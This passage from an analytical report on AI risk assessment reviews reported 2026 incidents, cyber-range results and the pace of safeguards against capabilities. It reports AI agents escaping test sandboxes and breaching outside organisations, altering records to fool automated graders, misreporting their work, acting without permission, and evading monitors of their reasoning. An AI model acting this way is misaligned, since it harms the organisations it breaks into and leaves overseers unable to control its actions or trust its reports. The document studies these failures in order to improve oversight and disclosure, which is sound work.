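Developers instead have evidence from planning exercises and expert opinion. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic arranged an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that AI can now make up for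 much of the expertise that planners lack. But all the biologists had doctorates, no group worked without AI, and nobody had to make the plan work in a laboratory.

Anthropic's other findings suggest why novices might gain less. The model gave overoptimistic plans, got some figures wrong by a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as figures. People who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's three chemistry experts also disagreed sharply about how much the model helped. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of zero. Anyone using those ratings in a numerical model would probably learn more by finding out why they differed than by averaging them.

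### Do the numbers help?

Critics of numerical estimates worry about false precision. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, argue that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no similar past events to count and no established theory to calculate from, so their estimates are personal judgements presented as numbers. Nobody can check whether a forecaster who is good at predicting elections is also good at predicting unprecedented disasters. A government that acts on these guesses may restrict useful technology.

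Estimates from inside an organisation can also drift towards what it wants to hear. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate more than 1,000 times the managers' estimate.

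But the same example also supports using numbers. If both groups had called the risk "low", nobody would have noticed how much they disagreed. Numbers also let people find the source of a disagreement. Two assessors whose estimates of biological risk differ tenfold might discover that they agree about AI's abilities and disagree only about how many people would attempt an attack.

Nuclear power offers a more encouraging precedent. In 1975 a US government study calculated the risk of reactor accidents by following chains of equipment failures and human errors. Three years later an official review led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The study's figure for total risk therefore deserved little trust, but its comparison of causes was useful. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to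 the danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. In 1979 a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

For now, the right use of numerical models of AI risk seems to be helping developers compare safeguards. The models can't yet show that a catastrophic risk is one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest against estimates of that kind, and it applies just as much to reassuring ones. Rating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe "very low" is also a forecast without a track record, and leaving out the number makes it harder to test.

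### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this weak, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. For example, METR's review of the automated-research section found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, but it did not show that the risk was high. That finding is a reason to stop, or at least to gather more evidence, if Anthropic must prove that its models are safe, but it does not change the decision if critics must prove danger.

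The strongest reason to place the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. Anthropic, for example, redacted many of its leading indicators of research acceleration from its public risk report because they are sensitive. It may have good reasons for that, but critics would need those figures to prove danger. Putting the burden on critics would also reward companies for testing less, since dangers are harder to prove when nobody tests for them.

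Developers can fairly reply that nobody can prove a general-purpose system safe in every situation. A strict demand for proof would prevent the release of any useful model, which would hurt, among others, defenders who need AI to find flaws in their software. Assessors can also always think of another way for things to go wrong, so if developers bear the burden of proof without an agreed standard of evidence, assessors can delay a release indefinitely.

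Courts vary the standard of proof as well as the burden, so the state needs stronger evidence to imprison someone than a neighbour needs to win damages. For AI, the standard could depend on the possible loss. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a release would do good, the release is worthwhile only if its chance of causing one is below 0.1%. The developer would then have to show that the risk is below 0.1%, not that it is zero, with a margin for the weakness of its evidence. It would have to do this even if critics couldn't show that a catastrophe was likely.

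Estimates for catastrophes may never convincingly meet that standard, but forecasters could earn some trust by predicting smaller harms. Cyber models are the best place to start. A developer could publish how many successful attacks of a certain kind it expects people to carry out with its model over the next six months, then count the ones it finds. If it expected 20 and found 200, nobody should rely on the same method to estimate that the risk of a disaster is one in 10,000.

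## What the incidents of 2026 show

Counting real incidents is a useful check on a risk estimate, but the events of 2026 showed how incomplete such a count can be. AI agents acted against real organisations during training or evaluation, and in some cases nobody noticed for months.

### What an incident can prove

A single incident can refute a claim that something can't happen. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests in a sandbox meant to keep agents off the internet. In July 2026, agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. The escape showed that the sandbox was not secure, regardless of how many earlier tests had ended without trouble.

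A single failure does not always refute a claim about a rate. If a developer claims that containment fails in fewer than one run in 10,000, one failure in 100 runs is strong evidence against the claim, but one failure in 100,000 runs is no evidence against it.

A period with no known incidents proves much less. Until late July, Anthropic knew of no such breaches by its own models. It then searched the records of old tests and found three, the earliest from April. If incidents happened at random, once every two months on average, and a company noticed a quarter of them, it would notice none in 69% of three-month periods, although only 22% of those periods would be free of incidents.

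### How long the incidents stayed hidden

| Case | Event | Developer or tester noticed | Public disclosure | From event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Late July | 30 July | Over three months or nearly so for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Confirmed in September | About four months |
| OpenAI model and the Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September | About three months |
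| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 10 days to OpenAI's disclosure |
| Agents overreach in a UK AI Security Institute test | From 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | Up to 10 days |
| OpenAI model in training reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | 25 September | 5 days |

These delays have two parts. The time until someone notices depends mostly on monitoring. The time from then until disclosure depends on how long the investigation takes and how willing the organisation is to publish bad news.

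In the Hugging Face case, the main weakness was monitoring. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the breach began, when the agents had already finished. The company needed one more day to link the alert to Hugging Face and another to tell the public. Hugging Face had already announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, though it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

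OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. On 26 May, agents in training got unauthorised internet access, and around that time an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and going online when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken over internal software. They took it offline and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others, which seems fair. Leaders responsible for incident response did not know how much the agents were communicating, so more alerts alone would not have solved the problem.

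In another case, OpenAI did not tell the public that its agents had written to outside websites, including a dormant German wiki for software developers, where researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts. It acknowledged this omission only after those researchers published their findings in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It then promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) objected that the company's agents had tried to evade its safeguards on a larger scale than it had disclosed. He also cited reports that it had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

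The table seems to show delays shrinking from months to days, but part of that improvement may not be real. A table compiled in the autumn can't include a September incident that takes four months to become public, only those that became public quickly. For a fair comparison, assessors would have to wait until every incident had the same amount of time to become public, say a year, and then compare the shares from each period that did so within 30 days.

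Whatever the trend, OpenAI's eight days were too slow for a break-in that took three.

### What the testers had switched off

Cybersecurity testers often remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. This makes it more important to contain the test, and in these cases the containment had gaps.

| Test | Reduced or allowed on purpose | Misconfigured or missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face breach | Filters for dangerous cyber requests, the standing instructions used in products, automatic review of risky actions | Flaws in software shared between tests, incomplete monitoring of agents' reasoning |
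| Tests in which Anthropic's models breached three organisations | The monitoring and classifiers used on public versions | Internet access that should not have been available |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model, live internet access | Instructions on how agents could use the internet |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | Some of the usual safeguards | A connection to the internet, a fictional target with the name of a real website |

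Irregular tests models for developers. In its test, the agents had been told they had no internet access, and one attacked the real website, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute did let its agents download tools from the internet and told them which simulated networks they could attack, but never explained what else they could do online.

### Security errors or models that overreach

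These incidents can be read as ordinary security errors in unusual test conditions. Software executive Prashanth Tondapu, in *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, stresses that none of them happened in a normal consumer product and none shows a model deciding to escape human control. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in the summer that disclosures by two developers within nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

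OpenAI's later experiments partly support this reading. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its products, attempts to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Its product safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. But OpenAI ran these checks after it knew what the agents had done, and known attacks are much easier to catch than new ones. The drop may also be too small, because customers run agents far more often than testers do.

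The other reading is that the models went beyond their instructions in ways their developers had not contained. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but it still broke into the company.

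OpenAI's training records contain good evidence for this reading. During training that contributed to the main model in the breach, agents increasingly cheated and tried to probe the surrounding systems, partly because they were rewarded when this succeeded. Some models also tried to alter records so that automated graders wouldn't notice, but OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. In an earlier post, OpenAI wrote that previous models usually stopped when they hit a barrier, whereas a newer internal model often kept trying.

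Impossible tasks made this worse. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI can remove such tasks from its tests, but customers will also ask agents to do impossible things.

OpenAI has moved towards the second reading. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the company first treated the breach mainly as a security issue, but by 25 September was attributing it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

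The two readings are compatible, and which fits better depends on the case. Irregular's incident was mostly a configuration error. At Hugging Face, a better sandbox might have prevented the breach, but it would not have removed the agents' tendency to look for a way out. In the earlier formula, repairing a sandbox lowers *f*, the chance that safeguards fail, but *N*, the number of attempts, may keep growing as agents become more persistent and more numerous.

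Test conditions that are unusual for customers are common inside AI companies, where the most capable models run first, so the phrase "unusual test conditions" is also less reassuring than it sounds. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models used internally often lack safeguards and may not have had much safety testing. He thought this may have contributed to some recent incidents, but didn't name any.

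### The pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training for its upcoming products. OpenAI said in a post that parts of its work on Astra remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

Twenty-three days later, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models.

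Detection was much better than in July, but prevention had failed again, and the response was slower than OpenAI's own plan seemed to require. The company wrote in its August report that staff who receive an urgent alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent that could do serious damage in an hour would have finished before the run stopped.

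Both pauses followed unauthorised activity on the internet, so they show one part of risk management working after another had failed. A pause is good evidence that a company will make some sacrifice when it finds a problem, but not that it can find problems before they affect anyone else.

OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging because it came before the public could use the model. In internal tests, the model sometimes went ahead without permission or misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. But without a published bar, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI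 would apply the same standard under more commercial pressure.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then, OpenAI had used teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them reach the live internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these problems, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training without internet access on 1 October.

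In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

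OpenAI seems to have improved its containment, but the evidence that the model itself improved, and so needs less containment, is weaker. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its work, so a comparison with that model would be more useful. After finding that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests. It also limited access to versions with fewer cyber refusals.

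### Why the counts are hard to read

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, lists 233 AI incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. This 55% rise doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI became, because the count also depends on how much people use AI and what share of incidents the count includes. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by about 22%. If the count included 10% of real incidents in 2024 and 15% in 2025, the real totals would be about 2,330 and 2,410, which is almost no rise.

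The number of known incidents can also grow because someone has started looking for them. OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations by 25 September and more than 100 by late October. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. The increase mostly reflects progress in the search and doesn't show that misbehaviour doubled in a month. Ranking OpenAI below a company that hasn't searched would also be unfair. Even a thorough search can miss cases, and Chan called the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

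Definitions can change totals even more. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded only 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, while OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. Someone could honestly count the UK institute's case as one incident, 10 runs in which agents overreached, or 19 unsanctioned actions.

Two of the 2026 disclosures give the total number of runs, so we can calculate how often incidents occurred. Agents overreached in 8.2% of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs of its challenge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three breaches.

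The institute's rate is about 1,900 times as high as Anthropic's, but that ratio doesn't measure the relative danger of their testing. The institute gave every agent internet access and counted any unsanctioned action against outsiders, while Anthropic searched many kinds of test for unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two. Judging which model was more prone to overreach would also require knowing how many of the 122 runs each model had.

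The most useful incident rate would come from giving each new model the same tasks under the same conditions. For everyday use, developers could report incidents per million hours of agent work with tool access, separately for internal and public use. They already have the logs needed to calculate these rates.

### What aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it.

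The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, has run it since 1976 because few people wanted to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and close calls in confidence. NASA removes identifying details and warns the industry about hazards. The aviation regulator generally won't fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days.

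The AI industry had its own near misses in May and June, when OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet or raised alarms but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had shared a short warning then, other testers could have checked their own systems. Anthropic checked its systems within days of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and found its three breaches. But a warning doesn't guarantee that others will act on it. The UK institute began its test four days after the disclosure, with internet access on and some safeguards off.

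Aviation's confidential reporting system would be harder to copy for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft, so a report with the names removed can stay anonymous, but a detailed report about a frontier model could come from only a few companies. Confidentiality can't apply in the same way once an agent has entered someone else's computers, because the owner needs to know quickly. In aviation, airlines must report accidents and serious incidents to independent investigators, while the separate confidential system collects the much larger number of close calls. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, so near-miss reporting would help AI developers find hazards but would not show how often they occur.

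### Duties to report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to Fortune (2026), the deadline is 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports need not become public. In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when it had received it.

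Fortune also wrote that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. That is true of public disclosure, but California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential, and the state will publish anonymised summaries once a year.

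The California definition is narrow. Most of it covers deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already begun. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies. If a model tried to escape and failed, usually nobody would have to report it.

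The deadlines also have a weakness: they start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic published its findings within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure, but its earliest breach had by then gone unnoticed for about three months. Such a deadline does not shorten the delay before discovery, and it gives a company that would rather not know about incidents a reason not to search for them. Lawmakers could require developers to keep records of what their agents do online, search those records at regular intervals, and state in each report how many runs they searched.

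## Comparing the speed of safeguards with the speed of capabilities

Incident reports reveal failures only after they happen. To tell earlier whether safeguards are falling behind, an assessor has to compare how fast safeguards improve with how fast models become more dangerous, but the two have no common unit. Testers measure hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and safeguards by the share of attacks that get through or the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak.

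The time needed to find a jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two systems released six months apart. Over six months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grew about 2.4-fold, based on a February 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The ratio of these figures, about 17, doesn't measure how much more safeguards improved than capabilities. Someone who spends seven hours finding a jailbreak may then use it for weeks, so an extra hour of jailbreaking doesn't cancel an extra hour of hacking ability. In addition, the jailbreak tests were about biological weapons, not hacking.

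Anyone claiming that safeguards are falling behind therefore needs to state how the measures are related. In the formula *E* = *N* × *p* × *f*, this means specifying how much *p*, an unhindered attacker's chance of success, rises with task length, and how much *f*, the chance that safeguards fail, falls with extra expert hours. People who assume different relationships can draw opposite conclusions from the same test results.

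### Cyber ability has outrun the forecasts

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that an April letter from British ministers to businesses cited an AISI finding that cyber capabilities were doubling every four months.

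The differences between these estimates compound quickly. Over two years, doubling every eight months produces eightfold growth, doubling every 4.7 months produces about 34-fold growth, and doubling every four months produces 64-fold growth.

A trend based on a few models can shift a lot when one strong model arrives, so it is unwise to treat any of these figures as constant. But AISI's forecasts have tended to be too low. The institute kept raising them during 2026 and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. Safeguard planners should probably allow for growth somewhat faster than the latest estimate.

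### Five months to build, five hours to solve

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testers to attack. This one imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

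Each model started with a network connection but no login details. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the model had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems. AISI gave the models this goal but no hints.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
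| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts. This doesn't prove that it always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, and AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

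AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Before April, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones, an easier AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. GPT-6 Astra came out five months later.

The contrast between five months of building and five hours of hacking matters mainly for how tests are designed. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles while testers build a range like this one. To keep the range useful for a year after they finish, testers would have to design it for models that handle tasks 12 times as long as models could handle when building began. If they had relied on the eight-month estimate, they would have planned for tasks only 4.4 times as long.

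Attacking Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to intrusions, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models in effect began inside the network. AISI plans to test starting points both outside and inside the network in the next version.

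The institute nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could indeed have improved the results. But the router error and the missing defenders made the task easier, so the results aren't clearly a floor for what the models could do to a real company. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British business networks unaided, but he doesn't regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

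AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so Zero Energy is evidence about *p* but not *f*. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests. Those protections may well lower the risk, but no one can say whether they make up for the jump in ability until OpenAI shows how much they lower *f*.

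### The break-even rate

Suppose that exposure, the danger before safeguards (*N* × *p*), doubles at a steady rate. To hold residual risk level, the failure rate must fall just as fast:

$$f(t) = f_0 \times 2^{-t/d}$$

where *f*<sub>0</sub> is the failure rate at the start, *t* is the time in months and *d* is the number of months in which exposure doubles. The table starts from a failure rate of 20% and uses AISI's three doubling times.

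| Exposure doubles every | Growth per year | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 20% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 20% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 months | 8 times | 20% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.04% |

With capabilities doubling every four months, the failure rate of safeguards must fall by seven-eighths each year just to keep risk constant, and that level of risk may already be too high. Even if a developer halved its failure rate every six months, its residual risk would double every year.

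The table assumes that the doubling time covers attempts as well as ability. If *p* alone doubled every four months and the number of attempts doubled every year, exposure would grow 16-fold a year. The failure rate would then have to fall from 20% to 0.08% in two years.

Developers would also find it harder to show that their safeguards were keeping pace, because the number of test attacks they needed would grow about as fast as the danger. If no test attacks got through, a developer would need about 14 independent attacks to claim with 95% confidence that at most 20% would succeed. It would need about 120 to claim a limit of 2.5%, 960 for 0.3% and 7,700 for 0.04%.

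### The missing link between task length and danger

Nobody has shown that exposure doubles when task length does. The break-even table simply assumes it. A more general version of the assumption is

$$\text{exposure} \propto L^{k}$$

where *L* is the length of task a model can complete and *k* is how strongly exposure responds to it. The table sets *k* to 1. If task length grows eightfold in a year and *k* is 0.5, exposure grows only 2.8-fold, so a 20% failure rate has to fall to 7.1%. If *k* is 2, exposure grows 64-fold and the failure rate has to fall to 0.3%. A developer that reached 2.5% would be well ahead in one case and far behind in the other.

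There are decent reasons to expect a low *k*. Real attackers still have to get into a network and avoid or outpace its defenders, as AISI stresses in the passage Mathur quotes. And the number of people who want to attack a hospital or a bank needn't rise just because a model can work for longer.

On the other hand, an attack usually fails if the attacker can't complete one essential step, so a small gain in ability can make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. A constant *k* can't describe a change like that. For some attacks, exposure may stay close to zero for years and then jump within one model generation.

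Counts of real attacks could help show whether safeguards are keeping pace, but the available figures are crude. According to ITPro, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. At a constant growth rate, the monthly number would have had to double about once a month, much faster than any estimate for cyber ability. But a single large campaign could explain the jump, and victims may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks or more willing to report them. A year or two of monthly counts under a fixed definition would be much more informative.

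Money might serve as a rough common unit for comparing safeguards with capabilities. AISI's team needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If a jailbreak for GPT-6.2 Astra took as long, it would cost $1,800 at $300 an hour. An attacker who used it for a single $168 run would pay nearly 12 times as much as one with an unprotected model. Spread over 100 runs, the jailbreak would add only $18 to each, or 11%. Quick repairs and account bans would limit reuse, and an assessor could count the extra cost they impose. But this cost is a poor measure of how well safeguards stop attackers who can easily afford it, or people who wouldn't know whom to pay for a jailbreak.

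### Measuring the gap in months

Assessors can compare the speed of safeguards and capabilities without a common unit by measuring delays. The most direct measure is the number of months between a dangerous ability appearing in a model and the matching safeguard being in place. The count should start when anyone first uses the model, including the developer's own staff. Otherwise, a developer whose safeguards are ready on release day could report no delay, even after months of poorly protected internal use.

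Even a constant delay in safeguards can leave a widening gap in protection if progress speeds up. During a six-month delay, exposure grows 1.7-fold if it doubles every eight months and 2.8-fold if it doubles every four. Developers would have to shorten the delay to keep the gap from widening.

Another measure is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the newer gap holds, an open-weight model will match it at cyber tasks between January and April 2027. Haigh also expects open models with comparable cyber ability during 2027.

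After that, the safeguards on the closed model do little to keep the ability from attackers. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or strengthen its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. He also said that anyone can find about 15,000 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. For abilities that others will soon copy, safeguards on closed models mostly delay attackers, and their value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. The NCSC advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to take offline any internet-facing system they can't scan, patch or monitor.

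A shorter lag between closed and open models doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every 4.7 months in 2025, a lag of six to ten months meant that closed models could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as open ones could. If that length were now doubling every three months, a lag of four to seven months would mean tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long. The lag in months probably matters more to defenders, since they have to finish their repairs before a comparable open model arrives.

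A third measure is the time between OpenAI's own capability thresholds. The company first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and first designated one "Critical" seven months later, in September. Constantin reports that AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with the Critical rating for both Astra models. If the safeguards for Critical models take nine months to build, a developer that starts when it reaches High will be two months late if it moves between the levels at the same pace.

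The seven-month interval is only a rough guide to the time between the next pair of thresholds. OpenAI applied the High designation as a precaution, perhaps before a model had crossed that threshold, which would make the interval look longer than it was. There is also no reason to think that thresholds are evenly spaced. But the interval is easy to check, because OpenAI announced both designations publicly.

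### The institute's letter to the Prime Minister

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), who direct the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times, they described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this.

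The letter draws on three years of research into models and safeguards, and on data from developers and independent organisations. According to Inc. Russia, much of its evidence concerns how much of the work of building AI is now done by AI. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

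These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also plays a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research work, or smaller, because people have to check the results. Inc. Russia adds that many of the letter's statistics come from developers' own assessments, and that the letter says shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress. AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results could also slow it.

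The institute worries that, even without full automation, AI systems could write more code and run more experiments than people can review. Companies would then have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems, and an error those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so outsiders may learn about this change late.

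According to the letter, there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This is not a prediction that the techniques will fail, so whether it is a reason to slow down depends on who has the burden of proof. AISI does have some evidence of a decline in one area. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

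### Whether safety work can speed up too

AI could also speed up work on safeguards. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, described in August 2026, are AI agents that research how to make models behave as their developers intend. If such agents can find and test new safeguards continuously, the number of human safety researchers may no longer be the main limit on progress.

It would be premature to count all the safety research that AI agents produce as progress, because people still have to tell the good work from the bad. One danger described in Anthropic's risk report is that a model quietly does poor safety research. AI also can't easily speed up some of the work. A trial of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory takes weeks, however fast an agent analyses the data. AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, warns that faster AI research could outpace the measurement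 of capabilities, the assessment of risks and the testing of safeguards. It also gives weight to the possibility that progress will slow.

Speeding up safety and capability research equally would widen any gap between them. Suppose exposure doubles every four months and the failure rate of safeguards halves every six, so that residual risk doubles once a year. If AI made both twice as fast, exposure would double every two months, the failure rate would halve every three, and residual risk would double twice a year. Equal acceleration helps only if safeguards are already ahead. Otherwise, safety work has to speed up more than capability work.

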